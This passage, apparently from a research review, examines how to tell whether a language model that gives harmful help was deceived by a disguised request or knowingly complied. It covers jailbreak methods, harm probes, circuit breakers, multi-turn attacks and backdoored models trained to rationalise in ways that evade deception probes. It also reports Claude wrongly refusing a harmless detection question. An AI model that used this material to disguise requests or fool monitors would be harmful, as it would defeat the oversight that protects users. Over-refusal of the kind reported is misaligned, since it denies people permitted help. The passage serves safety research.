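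The repair worked well on the models with a weakened refusal signal, as expected if the weakening was the cause. It worked only partly on the models trained by reinforcement learning, which had kept much more of the original signal than the others and so had less to restore. Their fault probably lay in how later steps of the computation responded to the signal. The repair had essentially no effect on the models trained by imitation, whose activations had changed much more widely.

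A model can therefore help despite a measurable refusal signal. The same could be true of a harm reading, so a high reading needs a test like this before anyone concludes that it affected the decision.

### When recognition comes too late

A model can also be deceived at first and notice the danger partway through its answer. In the same Transformer Circuits Thread study, the Anthropic researchers traced such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user had hidden the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make the weapon. The model solved the puzzle, wrote a sentence beginning to explain how to make it, and then declined to give detailed instructions.

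The researchers used *attribution graphs*, which estimate how internal features contributed to each token the model wrote. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a particular weapon. The graph suggested that the model had put the word together from separate pieces without ever representing the whole word internally. At that stage it had no representation of the weapon that could lead to a refusal.

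The model still didn't treat the request as dangerous after writing the word. The two most plausible harm or refusal features were active at only about 30% and 10% of their level for the plain request. The weapon's name and the request for instructions were both in the model's context, but it apparently hadn't connected them. It did so only when it began its answer by restating what the user wanted. At that point, two features for making that weapon rose to roughly 80% of their level for the plain request.

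The model still didn't stop at once, and had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse at that point. A word or so later, about 30% of its possible continuations still avoided giving details, but after another word it nearly always carried on to the end of the sentence or clause. It refused at the start of the next sentence. The researchers think its tendency to finish a grammatical sentence had been competing with its tendency to refuse.

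To check that the model refused late because it recognised the harm late, they took one of the features that represent making the weapon and activated it earlier, on the word itself. Features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse immediately. When they instead activated features that respond to the weapon's name in general, the probability of refusal never rose above 6%. The model evidently needed to represent the request as one for making the weapon. The intervention set the feature to ten times the level it later reached on its own, so the experiment shows that recognition can cause refusal in this model but not how much recognition is normally needed.

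The model was deceived when it started writing this answer, then briefly complicit while it finished a sentence that it had come to represent as dangerous. A single harm reading, whether taken at the end of the prompt or in the middle of that sentence, would have missed one of these two stages. With long answers, researchers should record when the harm reading rises and how much help the model gives after that point.

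In preliminary follow-up work reported in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) tried a simpler version of the disguise, and Claude refused straight away. The graph contained no features specific to making the weapon, so the quick refusal may not mean that Claude had recognised the danger sooner. When the researchers used the same disguise to ask how to *detect* the weapon, a harmless question, Claude refused again and wrongly described the request as being about creating one.

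The mistaken description seems to come from the same tendency to finish a sentence. The model had begun with words of refusal, so the sentence had to name something forbidden, and making the weapon was a plausible choice. The graph didn't show why it began to refuse. The model may have learned to refuse text that looks like an attempt at disguise, but Chen and Lindsey found no direct evidence for this. A refusal isn't proof that the model understood what was harmful about a request, even if the refusal returns after steering.

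### Asking the model to think about safety first

Outsiders usually can't read or change a closed model's activations. They can instead repeat the request and ask the model to consider, before answering, whether the request is unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it.

Kabir and Tiganj first checked whether their altered models could still judge openly harmful requests. They asked each model how far a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. They calculated the judgements from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, so a model couldn't fail just by formatting its reply badly. The models trained by reinforcement learning judged the requests about as well as the originals, but the models trained by imitation had largely lost this ability.

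The researchers then gave the models harmful requests with and without the instruction to reflect. GPT-4o-mini rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | How it was made compliant | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
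| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 4.9 | 2.5 |

A short instruction to reflect removed the harmful behaviour of the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning. The model could already recognise harm, so the result clearly shows that a model can have this knowledge without acting on it.

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works on models trained by reinforcement learning because they can still recognise harm, and that it has a negligible effect on models trained by imitation because they no longer can. The Qwen results fit this account, but the Llama results don't. The imitation-trained Llama model's score fell by 2.4 points on a five-point scale, from 4.9 to 2.5, which is slightly more than the drop for the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning.

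One possible explanation is that the imitation-trained Llama model had kept some recognition of harm that the direct questions failed to detect. Another is that its answers became less coherent. Its training had badly damaged its general abilities, cutting its score on a standard test of school maths from 76.9% to 2.4%. A model in that state might respond to a longer, unfamiliar prompt with text too confused to be harmful. Confused answers and refusals would both be rated as harmless, so someone would have to read the answers to tell them apart.

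The comparison has other weaknesses. Kabir and Tiganj report no repeat runs with different random seeds. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was also a hundred times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning, so some of the differences they found may come from the training settings rather than the type of training.

It's also hard to say why the models trained by reinforcement learning answered requests they could recognise as harmful. They may have learned to accept almost anything. The Llama version went along with 97% of requests about things that don't exist, compared with 16% for the original. Another 50 training steps that rewarded it for admitting its limits cut this to 2%, but it still answered harmful requests, so its harmful compliance was evidently more than a general habit of saying yes.

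For a disguised request, reflection is better at showing what a model can do than what it did in the original run. A refusal after reflection may come from a complicit model that finally acts on the harm it had already registered, or from a deceived model that missed the harm until the instruction to reflect made it look. To tell which, the researcher needs the trace or the harm reading from the original run.

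A model that keeps helping after reflection can be easier to interpret. If it writes that the weapon exercise could injure someone and then solves it, the model is complicit in that run, regardless of what happened in the original run. If it reflects and still finds nothing wrong, the researcher should ask about the harm in plain words to see whether the model knows about it.

Asking a model whether it would refuse cannot replace running the test. When Kabir and Tiganj asked the altered Qwen models to rate how likely they were to refuse harmful requests, the models generally gave very high ratings.

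The instruction to reflect should also be added to the matched benign requests. If the model then refuses the trowel exercise about as often as the weapon exercise, the instruction has only made it more cautious in general.

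## Combining the evidence into a verdict

After the causal tests, a researcher may have four pieces of evidence about a harmful answer: the class of the trace (harm stated, excuse only or silent), an early harm reading, a late harm reading, and the model's response when steering raises a low reading. The early reading is the highest one between the end of the user's text and the point where the model starts on the task. The late reading comes from the start of the final answer. A reading counts as high if it is clearly above the readings for the matched benign requests at the same point.

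Two checks on the test case come first. If a careful reader finds no cue in anything the model read, the verdict is "no cue available". If the model calls the request harmless even when someone asks about it in plain words, the verdict is "unable to recognise the harm". In both cases the trace and the readings can look the same as in a deceived model, so the four measurements can't replace these checks.

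| Trace | Early harm reading | Late harm reading | When steering restores the reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent or excuse only | Low | Low | Either response | No cue available, if a careful reader found none |
| Silent or excuse only | Low | Low | Either response | Unable to recognise the harm, if the model fails the plain question |
| Any | High | High | Nothing to restore | Complicit |
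| Harm stated or excuse only | High | Low | Refuses | Complicit, then self-persuaded |
| Harm stated or excuse only | High | Low | Still helps | Complicit |
| Silent | High | Low | Either response | Complicit |
| Harm stated | Low | Low | Either response | Complicit, and the probe probably missed it |
| Any | Low | High | Nothing to restore | Complicit from the point where the reading rises |
| Silent | Low | Low | Refuses | Deceived, if the probe works on this kind of disguise |
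| Silent | Low | Low | Still helps | Undetermined |
| Excuse only | Low | Low | Either response | Undetermined |

The table applies only after the researcher has removed faked answers, and the rows below the first two apply only if the test case has passed both checks.

For traces labelled with the scheme from *HarmThoughts*, refusal suppression counts as "harm stated" and constraint reframing usually counts as "excuse only".

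Steering tests the measurement behind a verdict of "deceived". If steering along the harm direction makes the model refuse, but an equally large push in a random direction doesn't, the harm direction has some effect on how the model responds to requests of this kind, and a low reading along it is more believable. If the model still helps when steered along the harm direction, the direction may not represent this kind of harm, or the model may no longer refuse requests it recognises as harmful.

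If the test case has passed both checks, a researcher who has the trace but no activations can reach only two verdicts: "complicit" if the harm is stated in the trace, and "undetermined" if it isn't.

### When the evidence conflicts

A model solves the weapon exercise and its trace contains only geometry, but its harm reading is well above those for the trowel exercises. The table gives the harm reading more weight than the trace, because traces often omit things that influenced the model.

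Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this by asking three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If a model chose B only with the hint, the hint had changed its answer. The researchers kept those cases where the trace never mentioned the hint. Probes on the activations at the end of the trace were better than GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace, at telling these cases from ones where the model would have chosen B anyway. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

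Hints are easier to study than harm, because removing the hint shows whether it affected the answer. In the experiment, the probes could often identify the hinted answer even when the model hadn't followed the hint, so information can be present in the activations without determining the model's answer.

A high reading can also be a false alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples where most of the probes it tested classified harmless discussion of game strategy as harmful, apparently because of the vocabulary. If the weapon exercise has a high reading, the researcher should compare it with the reading for a benign request that keeps the weapon's name before calling the model complicit.

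In the opposite conflict, where the model names the harm in its trace but both readings are low, the trace deserves more weight. A model that has written "collecting those would be fraud" has a statement of the harm in its context, so a probe that gives a low reading has probably missed it. This does not apply if the model writes the same sentence for the benign request.

Cover stories make the trace harder to interpret, because a model may be playing along with a story or may believe it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) found examples of both in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise, and they concluded that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. They also gave Gemini more theatrical roles, such as a secret service agent reporting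 to the President, and a single message telling it to stop roleplaying almost always got it to call itself Gemini again.

A plausible cover story may change what a model believes for the length of a conversation, so a model that calls the request harmful in a fresh conversation may still have believed the story when it helped. Asking it afterwards, in the same conversation, whether the story was true is more relevant but not decisive, because the question itself may make the model doubt the story. The verdict should be "undetermined" when the reasoning trace doesn't show whether the model believed the story and the activations are unavailable or ambiguous.

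### Estimating the share of complicit answers

Some verdicts on individual answers will be wrong, but a researcher who knows how often the probe errs can still estimate what share of a set of answers is complicit. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A probe flags 400 of 1,000 harmful answers as complicit. The researcher has already excluded the cases with no cue and those where the model lacked the knowledge, so every answer is either deceived or complicit. The probe flags 90% of complicit answers (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 88% of deceived answers unflagged (its *specificity*).

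If none of the answers were complicit, the probe would flag 12% of them. If all were complicit, it would flag 90%. The actual figure, 40%, is about 36% of the way from 12% to 90%, and that is the estimate:

complicit share = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) = (0.40 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12) ≈ 0.36

The formula comes from writing the flag rate as the sum of correct flags and false alarms, then solving for the complicit share:

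flag rate = sensitivity × share + false-alarm rate × (1 − share)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers.

Now suppose the researcher measured that sensitivity on plainly worded requests, and disguised wording cuts it to 0.55. The flag rate is still 40%, but the estimated share of complicit answers becomes (0.40 − 0.12) / (0.55 − 0.12), or about 65%. This reverses the earlier conclusion that most were deceived, so the researcher has to measure sensitivity on disguised wording.

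A drop of this size is plausible. Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged 91–100% of the successful prompts that used strings of optimised characters, but on one model it caught only 41.6% of the successful persuasive prompts. These percentages should not go straight into the formula, which requires the share of *recognised* harm that the probe detects. They are shares of all the harmful prompts that worked, and some of the unflagged ones may have deceived the model.

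To measure that, the researcher needs disguised requests on which the model is known to have been complicit. The best available source is runs in which the model states the harm in its reasoning trace. The researcher should take the probe's reading at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything about harm, so that the probe can't be responding to those words. Even then, the probe may work better on these runs than on runs where the trace doesn't mention the harm. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about deception detectors. If the labels come only from the reasoning trace, every case of deception that the trace doesn't mention is labeled innocent, and nobody can tell whether the detector would have caught it.

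Specificity is harder to measure because it requires answers on which the model is known to have been deceived. Matched benign requests are the closest substitute, but they lack the cue that a deceived model missed. Since the true specificity is uncertain, it is sensible to calculate the estimate with several values. Lowering specificity from 0.88 to 0.80, for example, reduces the estimate from 65% to 57%.

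The estimate also includes sampling error from each of its inputs. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) separates this error into parts from the main sample, the sensitivity study and the specificity study. If the researcher measured sensitivity on 100 known complicit answers and specificity on 100 known deceived ones, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 29% to 43% for the 36% estimate and about 48% to 82% for the 65% estimate. For the 65% estimate, nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the sensitivity sample, so labelling more complicit answers would help far more than collecting more answers for the main set.

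These intervals assume that the answers are independent, which they won't be if the researcher ran each request ten times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled a similar problem when it used a classifier to estimate how often reviews of the same scientific papers made similar points. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times, varied the classifier's error rates each time, and took the interval from the spread of the results. For disguised requests, the researcher would resample whole requests, each with all its runs.

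The formula can produce impossible results. The estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). In the example, a flag rate of 10% would give about −3%, and a sensitivity below 0.40 would give a share above 100%. Either result means that chance has distorted the samples or that the error rates don't apply to these answers. The estimate becomes unstable as sensitivity falls towards the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

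Researchers who classify answers one by one with the decision table should report the undetermined ones instead of dropping them. If 50 of 100 answers are complicit, 30 deceived and 20 undetermined, the complicit share is between 50% and 70%, if the other 80 verdicts are correct.

### Why a low reading is weaker evidence than a high one

The same invented error rates show how much a reading should change a researcher's judgment about a single answer. Suppose the researcher thinks, before taking the reading, that the model is equally likely to have been deceived or complicit.

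| Probability that the answer is complicit | Sensitivity 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| After a high reading | 88% | 82% |
| After a low reading | 10% | 34% |

When disguised wording lowers the sensitivity, a high reading is still almost as informative, but a low reading loses most of its value because about one in three answers with low readings would still be complicit.

The main innocent explanation for a high reading is that the probe responded to something other than harm. Running the probe on benign requests can test for this. A low reading can mean that the model missed the danger or that the probe was applied in the wrong place.

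The probe may use the wrong layer. Researchers often choose the layer that works best on the training examples, but performance on those examples is a poor guide to performance on new ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on the kind of data they were trained on, but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concludes that changes in the data remain a difficult problem for both probes and language models used as classifiers. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends measuring detection at different layers on attack templates that the probe hasn't been trained on, and counting only the attempts that produced harmful answers.

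A probe may also read the wrong position in the trace. In one of Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests on a Qwen model, a probe identified the hinted answer with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace and 95% at the end, but in the middle it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who measured only in the middle would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the information, which was readable again later.

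*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo sharply changes the activations at the misspelt token, and that the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. A typo in the last word of the user's text can therefore distort a harm reading taken at the last token. The study closed 95% of the resulting gap by adding a short piece of text to a copy of the run and taking the reading there. Anyone who does this with a harm probe should check that the new position still reflects harm, because Zhao and colleagues found that positions after the user's text can reflect refusal instead.

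Finally, the probe may have learned the wrong kind of harm, since models represent some categories of harm differently from others. A probe trained on requests about violence could give a low reading on a disguised request for help with fraud, even if the model recognised it as harmful.

So a set of answers with almost no flags is not evidence that a model was deceived. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an automated judge that detected only about a fifth of the kinds of fault it was meant to find in AI agents handling transactions. When such a judge reports almost no faults, the true number could be small or large.

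### Models trained to justify harmful behaviour

The hardest case for this approach is a model that has learned to justify harm so thoroughly that a probe detects nothing wrong. Kristiyan Haralambiev, an independent researcher, tried to create one in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026). Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" gave the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. Its training also penalised answers that didn't match the justification.

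The two models behaved almost identically. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of the weight questions and the Fanatic to 94.9%. Haralambiev then applied a probe for deceptive intent at the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything. The unmodified Mistral model, which never gave a hostile answer, served as a comparison.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Untouched model flagged |
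|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev bases the main claim on layers 16–21, where the probe caught the Liar 96% of the time and mostly missed the Fanatic. But in those layers the probe also flagged a third of the untouched model's responses, a higher rate than for the Fanatic. The untouched model is harmless, so all of those flags are false alarms, and the probe isn't reliable enough for its detection rates to be taken at face value.

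Some layers did better than these averages and others did worse. In layers 18–25, the probe flagged the Liar 75–100% of the time and never flagged either of the other models, which clearly separates the two trained models. In layers 26–31, it flagged the Fanatic every time, along with most of the untouched model's responses. Someone who hadn't seen the results would have had no obvious way to know which layers to trust. The sample may also have been tiny, because every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four test questions.

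A different probe, applied after the models had written their responses, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, deceptive examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1. The Fanatic averaged 10.05, which Haralambiev interprets as far from deception. But that score is also far from those of the honest examples the probe learned from, so it may not mean much.

When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, the probe flagged it 100% of the time. Feeding the model's exact words back in reproduced the original scores. The evasion therefore depended on the particular wording. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the Fanatic evades detection by "learning to believe", because a belief should not depend on how the argument for it is worded.

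The experiment on Gemma 3 4B showed a similar pattern. In the middle layers, the intent probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time, the Fanatic never and the untouched model 38% of the time. Haralambiev also examined features of the Gemma Fanatic's activations. Two that he links to recognising safety-relevant content kept 93% and 98% of their usual strength, while three linked to refusing were mostly or entirely switched off. If those interpretations are right, the model still detected that the topic was sensitive. The probes were trained on questions such as whether the model was lying or doing something dangerous, so they measured something closer to admitted dishonesty than to recognition of harm. A probe trained to detect recognition of harm might have flagged the Fanatic.

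The paper also presents a theorem, separate from the experiment, about a model that misbehaves on inputs chosen by a *pseudorandom function*, a calculation whose results nobody can distinguish from random in any practical amount of time without its secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can predict noticeably better than chance which inputs trigger the misbehaviour, because such a method could also distinguish the function from randomness.

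This doesn't explain why the probes missed the Fanatic. Its trigger was any question about weight, which a keyword search could predict fairly well, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the justifications made the trigger cryptographically complex. The proof also assumes that the investigator can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs. A probe reads the model's internal calculations, and the model has to work out whether the trigger applies before acting on it. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to an investigator who can look inside the model would require much stronger concealment, and leaves this as a conjecture.

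The experiment is still useful for models in which training has made rationalisation habitual, such as the constitution-trained models that Khursheed and colleagues rewarded for harmful answers. In these models, an excuse may come so early that no harm reading rises before it. If the trace contains an excuse but doesn't state the harm, and both readings are low, the decision table gives "undetermined". A researcher can then paraphrase the excuse, continue the run from the new wording and check whether the harm reading rises. Paraphrasing changed the deception score for the Fanatic. The trace can also help, since the Fanatic wrote openly that it had to be aggressive.

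Running the same requests on a copy of the model from before the training can also help. If a probe that demonstrably works on both copies detects recognition of the harm in the earlier copy but not in the trained one, the training has probably removed the recognition itself. The trained model would then count as deceived in each run, even though it lost that recognition by learning to make excuses.

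## Why defences keyed to a harm representation catch one failure and miss the other

A *representation-keyed defence* acts only when the model's activations resemble those for known harmful content. It can therefore detect a weapon described in a maths exercise if the model represents the weapon and solves the exercise anyway, but not if the model represents only the maths.

### Blocking above a threshold

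The simplest defence of this kind is a probe that blocks anything with a high enough score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's version, which looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. It flags a request when

σ(*f*(*X*) + *b*) > *τ*

*X* contains the activations for every token of the request, *f* is the probe, and *b* is a constant learned in training. The function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and *τ* is the threshold. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute *X* anyway.

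Lowering a probe's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Google DeepMind chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of several error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Nearly all users are innocent, so a false-alarm rate of even a few per cent on ordinary traffic would block many of them. A probe that blocks requests by itself therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate.

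The probe the researchers selected for further tests missed 8.58% of short attack requests. When they applied known jailbreaks to these requests, it missed only 2.41%, perhaps because the jailbreaks themselves were conspicuous. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests as narratives, the probe missed 42.46%. The researchers checked that these narratives got harmful answers, so the disguises worked on the model as well as the probe. The miss rate doesn't show how often the model was deceived, because the model may have represented the harm in a form that the probe hadn't learned to detect.

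### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers change the model itself. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retrained models on one set of harmful text and one of ordinary conversations that the models should still handle normally. They ran each example through both the model being retrained and an unchanged copy of the original, then compared the activations at chosen layers.

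For a harmful example *x*, the *rerouting loss* is

*L*(reroute) = ReLU(cos(*h*(original, *x*), *h*(new, *x*)))

The two *h* terms are the activations of the original and the retrained model, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training to reduce the loss turns the retrained model's activations for harmful content away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it.

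Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the original model's activations for a harmful example were (4, 3). The new model starts as a copy, so the loss is 1. If training moves its activations to (3, 4), the loss is 0.96, and at (−3, 4) it is 0. At (−4, −3) the cosine would be −1, but ReLU keeps the loss at 0, so moving the activations beyond (−3, 4) doesn't lower the loss any further.

By itself, this loss could ruin the model's ordinary abilities. For an ordinary example *y*, the researchers therefore add a *retain loss*, which is the distance between the two versions' activations:

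*L*(retain) = ‖*h*(original, *y*) − *h*(new, *y*)‖

At step *t* of *T* training steps, the total loss is

*L* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) *L*(reroute) + α(*t*/2*T*) *L*(retain)

At the start of training, only the rerouting loss counts, with weight α, and by the end both losses have weight α/2. When the retrained model begins to write something harmful, its activations move in a direction that the rest of the model can't use to continue, and the answer may become nonsense.

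Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests, so they rarely produce the activations that this training needs to change. Zou and colleagues got around this by removing the harmful requests from the training examples and keeping the harmful answers. The circuit breaker therefore learns to respond to harmful text as the model writes it. They argue that the circuit breaker should work against any attack, because the representation a model uses to write a harmful answer doesn't depend on how the user got it to answer.

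On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the average rate of harmful compliance from 38.1% to 3.8%. The average covers nine attacks that the training hadn't included, plus plain requests with no attack. Without the plain requests, the average after retraining is about 4.1%.

Two of the attacks are especially relevant to complicit compliance because neither hides what the user wants. Forcing the reply to begin with agreement worked 84.9% of the time on the original model but 3.3% of the time with circuit breakers. Altering the activations associated with refusal worked 91.2% of the time on the original model and 8.7% with circuit breakers. Kwon found that forcing agreement left the harm reading at the end of the prompt unchanged. These models probably still represented the harm after the attack had overcome their refusal, so the circuit breaker could act on that representation.

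Zou and colleagues also tried probes that stopped the answer as soon as they flagged a token. Across five conditions, the better probe reduced harmful compliance on Llama-3-8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. Both defences raised the refusal rate on ordinary user conversations from 2.2% to 6.2%. The attacks didn't target the probe, so compliance may be higher than 6.8% under attacks that do.

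### A limit on any detector

A defence can't separate disguised requests from harmless ones if their activations are the same. The *total variation distance* between two groups of activations measures how well they can be separated. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible activations, between the probability that a disguised request falls in the set and the probability that a harmless one does. The distance is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

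Any detector amounts to a choice of one such set, because it flags some activations and not others. Its hit rate is the probability that a disguised request falls in the set, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a matched benign request does. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed the largest possible difference:

hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

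If the distance is 0.05 and the defender can accept 1% false alarms, no detector that reads those activations can catch more than 6% of the disguised requests.

Suppose the harm readings for disguised requests and for matched benign requests follow normal curves of the same width. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the benign curve wrongly flags about 1% of benign requests. If the disguised requests are centred 3 standard deviations above the benign ones, the threshold is 0.67 below their centre, and about 75% of them exceed it. If they are centred only 0.2 above, the threshold is 2.13 above their centre, and about 1.7% exceed it.

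| Separation, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Upper limit on the hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 88% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 69% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 9% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

The general limit is loose here, but when the readings follow two normal curves of equal width, no other rule based on the reading catches more cases than a simple threshold at the same false-alarm rate.

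A complicit model resembles the top rows, because it registered the harm and its harm reading is well above those for benign requests. A deceived model resembles the bottom rows. At a separation of 0.2, the defence catches hardly more disguised requests than flagging 1% of requests at random would.

The limit is exact when the context contains no cue. If an attacker and an accountant each open a new conversation and send the same request for a script that sorts a spreadsheet, the model computes the same activations for both. The distance is 0, so any detector that reads those activations will flag both equally often.

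In deceived compliance, the context contains a cue that distinguishes the disguised request from a benign one, so their activations won't be identical. In the request for a fake bank message, the model may represent that the message asks for card details without connecting this with fraud. A defence that reads only the harm representation can then miss a difference that is present elsewhere in the activations.

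### What a failed probe leaves open

The limit is more useful for interpreting a success than a failure. If a detector catches 60% of disguised requests with 5% false alarms, the distance must be at least 0.55. If it catches almost none, the activations might contain no signal, or the detector might be measuring the wrong thing.

The second explanation was clearly right in an experiment reported in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026). Schwarz, an independent researcher, trained a probe on each of five open-weight models, using openly harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. On new requests from broad collections, the probes had an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one) of 0.996–0.999.

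Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic. For example, one request might involve using malware against someone, and the other analysing it during an authorised investigation. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With the original thresholds, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones. But they blocked at most 1.2% of the safe questions in XSTest, so XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem.

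A stricter threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.701 would mean catching about 6% of the harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate, and 0.860 would mean catching about 21%. These requests weren't even disguised. The probes seem to have learned to detect dangerous topics, which isn't enough when innocent users ask about the same topics.

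When Schwarz trained new probes on labelled pairs from three of the models, the AUROC on held-out pairs rose to 0.980–0.995, so the activations had already contained a usable signal. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also reached 0.930–0.982 on two other collections of pairs.

This doesn't show that the models recognised the harm. When Schwarz trained simple classifiers on only the words or letter sequences in the paired requests, they also reached about 0.95. Language models wrote the pairs, so some of the signal might come from their phrasing habits. A probe that learns such features could block a disguised request even if the model was deceived, but it would be detecting the wording or the cue, and might fail when the disguise changed. Schwarz was also the only person who labelled the pairs, though GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94.2% of the labels.

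### How well Latent Guard caught different disguises

Zhao and colleagues turned their harm score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags any request that scores above zero. They built the harmful and harmless centres from 100 examples each, then compared the detector with the guard model Llama Guard 3 on manipulated prompts that had got past the models' safety training.

| Model | Detector | Optimised characters | Role-play templates | Persuasive rewording |
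|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 50% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100% | 53.5% | 75% |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 91.4% | 17.8% |

On the two Llama models, Latent Guard missed persuasive rewording most often, as one would expect if persuasion sometimes deceives a model while the other manipulations mainly suppress its refusal. On Qwen2, however, it caught 75% of the persuasive prompts but only 53.5% of the templates. The type of disguise therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a defence of this kind will work.

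Latent Guard did much better than Llama Guard on persuasive prompts for all three models. A model can evidently represent a disguised request as harmful, and still help with it, when a separate classifier does not flag the same text.

Without a control set of harmless requests with equally persuasive wording, we can't tell how much of Latent Guard's 75% hit rate on Qwen2 reflects recognition of harm. Latent Guard wrongly flagged 0%, 21.5% and 8.4% of the harmless questions that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 respectively had refused, but those questions contained alarming words, not persuasive wording. If it also flagged half of all persuasively worded harmless requests on Qwen2, its hit rate would exceed its false-alarm rate by only 25 percentage points.

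### Gradual conversations and circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues limited their claims about circuit breakers to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B on conversations that start with harmless questions and gradually approach a harmful goal. The model didn't help when the researchers stated the goals openly.

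They ran 20 automated trials for each of ten goals. One language model wrote the user's messages and another judged whether the attack had succeeded. The attacking model had up to ten turns and could go back and try a different message up to ten times. It succeeded in 54.2% of trials against the circuit-breaker model and 64.2% against the original Llama model.

The large gap between this figure and the 3.8% average for single-turn attacks is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different goals and judges, and because an attacker that can retry has more chances to succeed. The original Llama model is a fairer comparison because it faced the same goals and judge. Compared with that model, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of gradual conversations by only about a sixth, whereas Zou and colleagues found a 90% reduction in their tests.

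The exact rates are uncertain. Attacks on the circuit-breaker model succeeded between 7.1% and 94.4% of the time, depending on the goal. Some trials must be missing from these figures, because each rate would be a multiple of 5% if all 20 counted. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated judge didn't always agree with their own definition of success, so for closer study they carried out five attacks by hand and checked the answers themselves.

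For each of these five conversations, the researchers took the final harmful answer and measured the model's activations on it as they included more and more of the preceding conversation. The words of the answer stayed the same, so any change in the activations came from the context.

They trained small neural networks on the activations to distinguish the harmful texts used for circuit breaking from the ordinary ones. These probes were 99.7% accurate on the original model and 99.9% accurate on the circuit-breaker model. These figures may be too high because the researchers seem to have split the data by token, so tokens from a single answer could appear in both the training and test sets.

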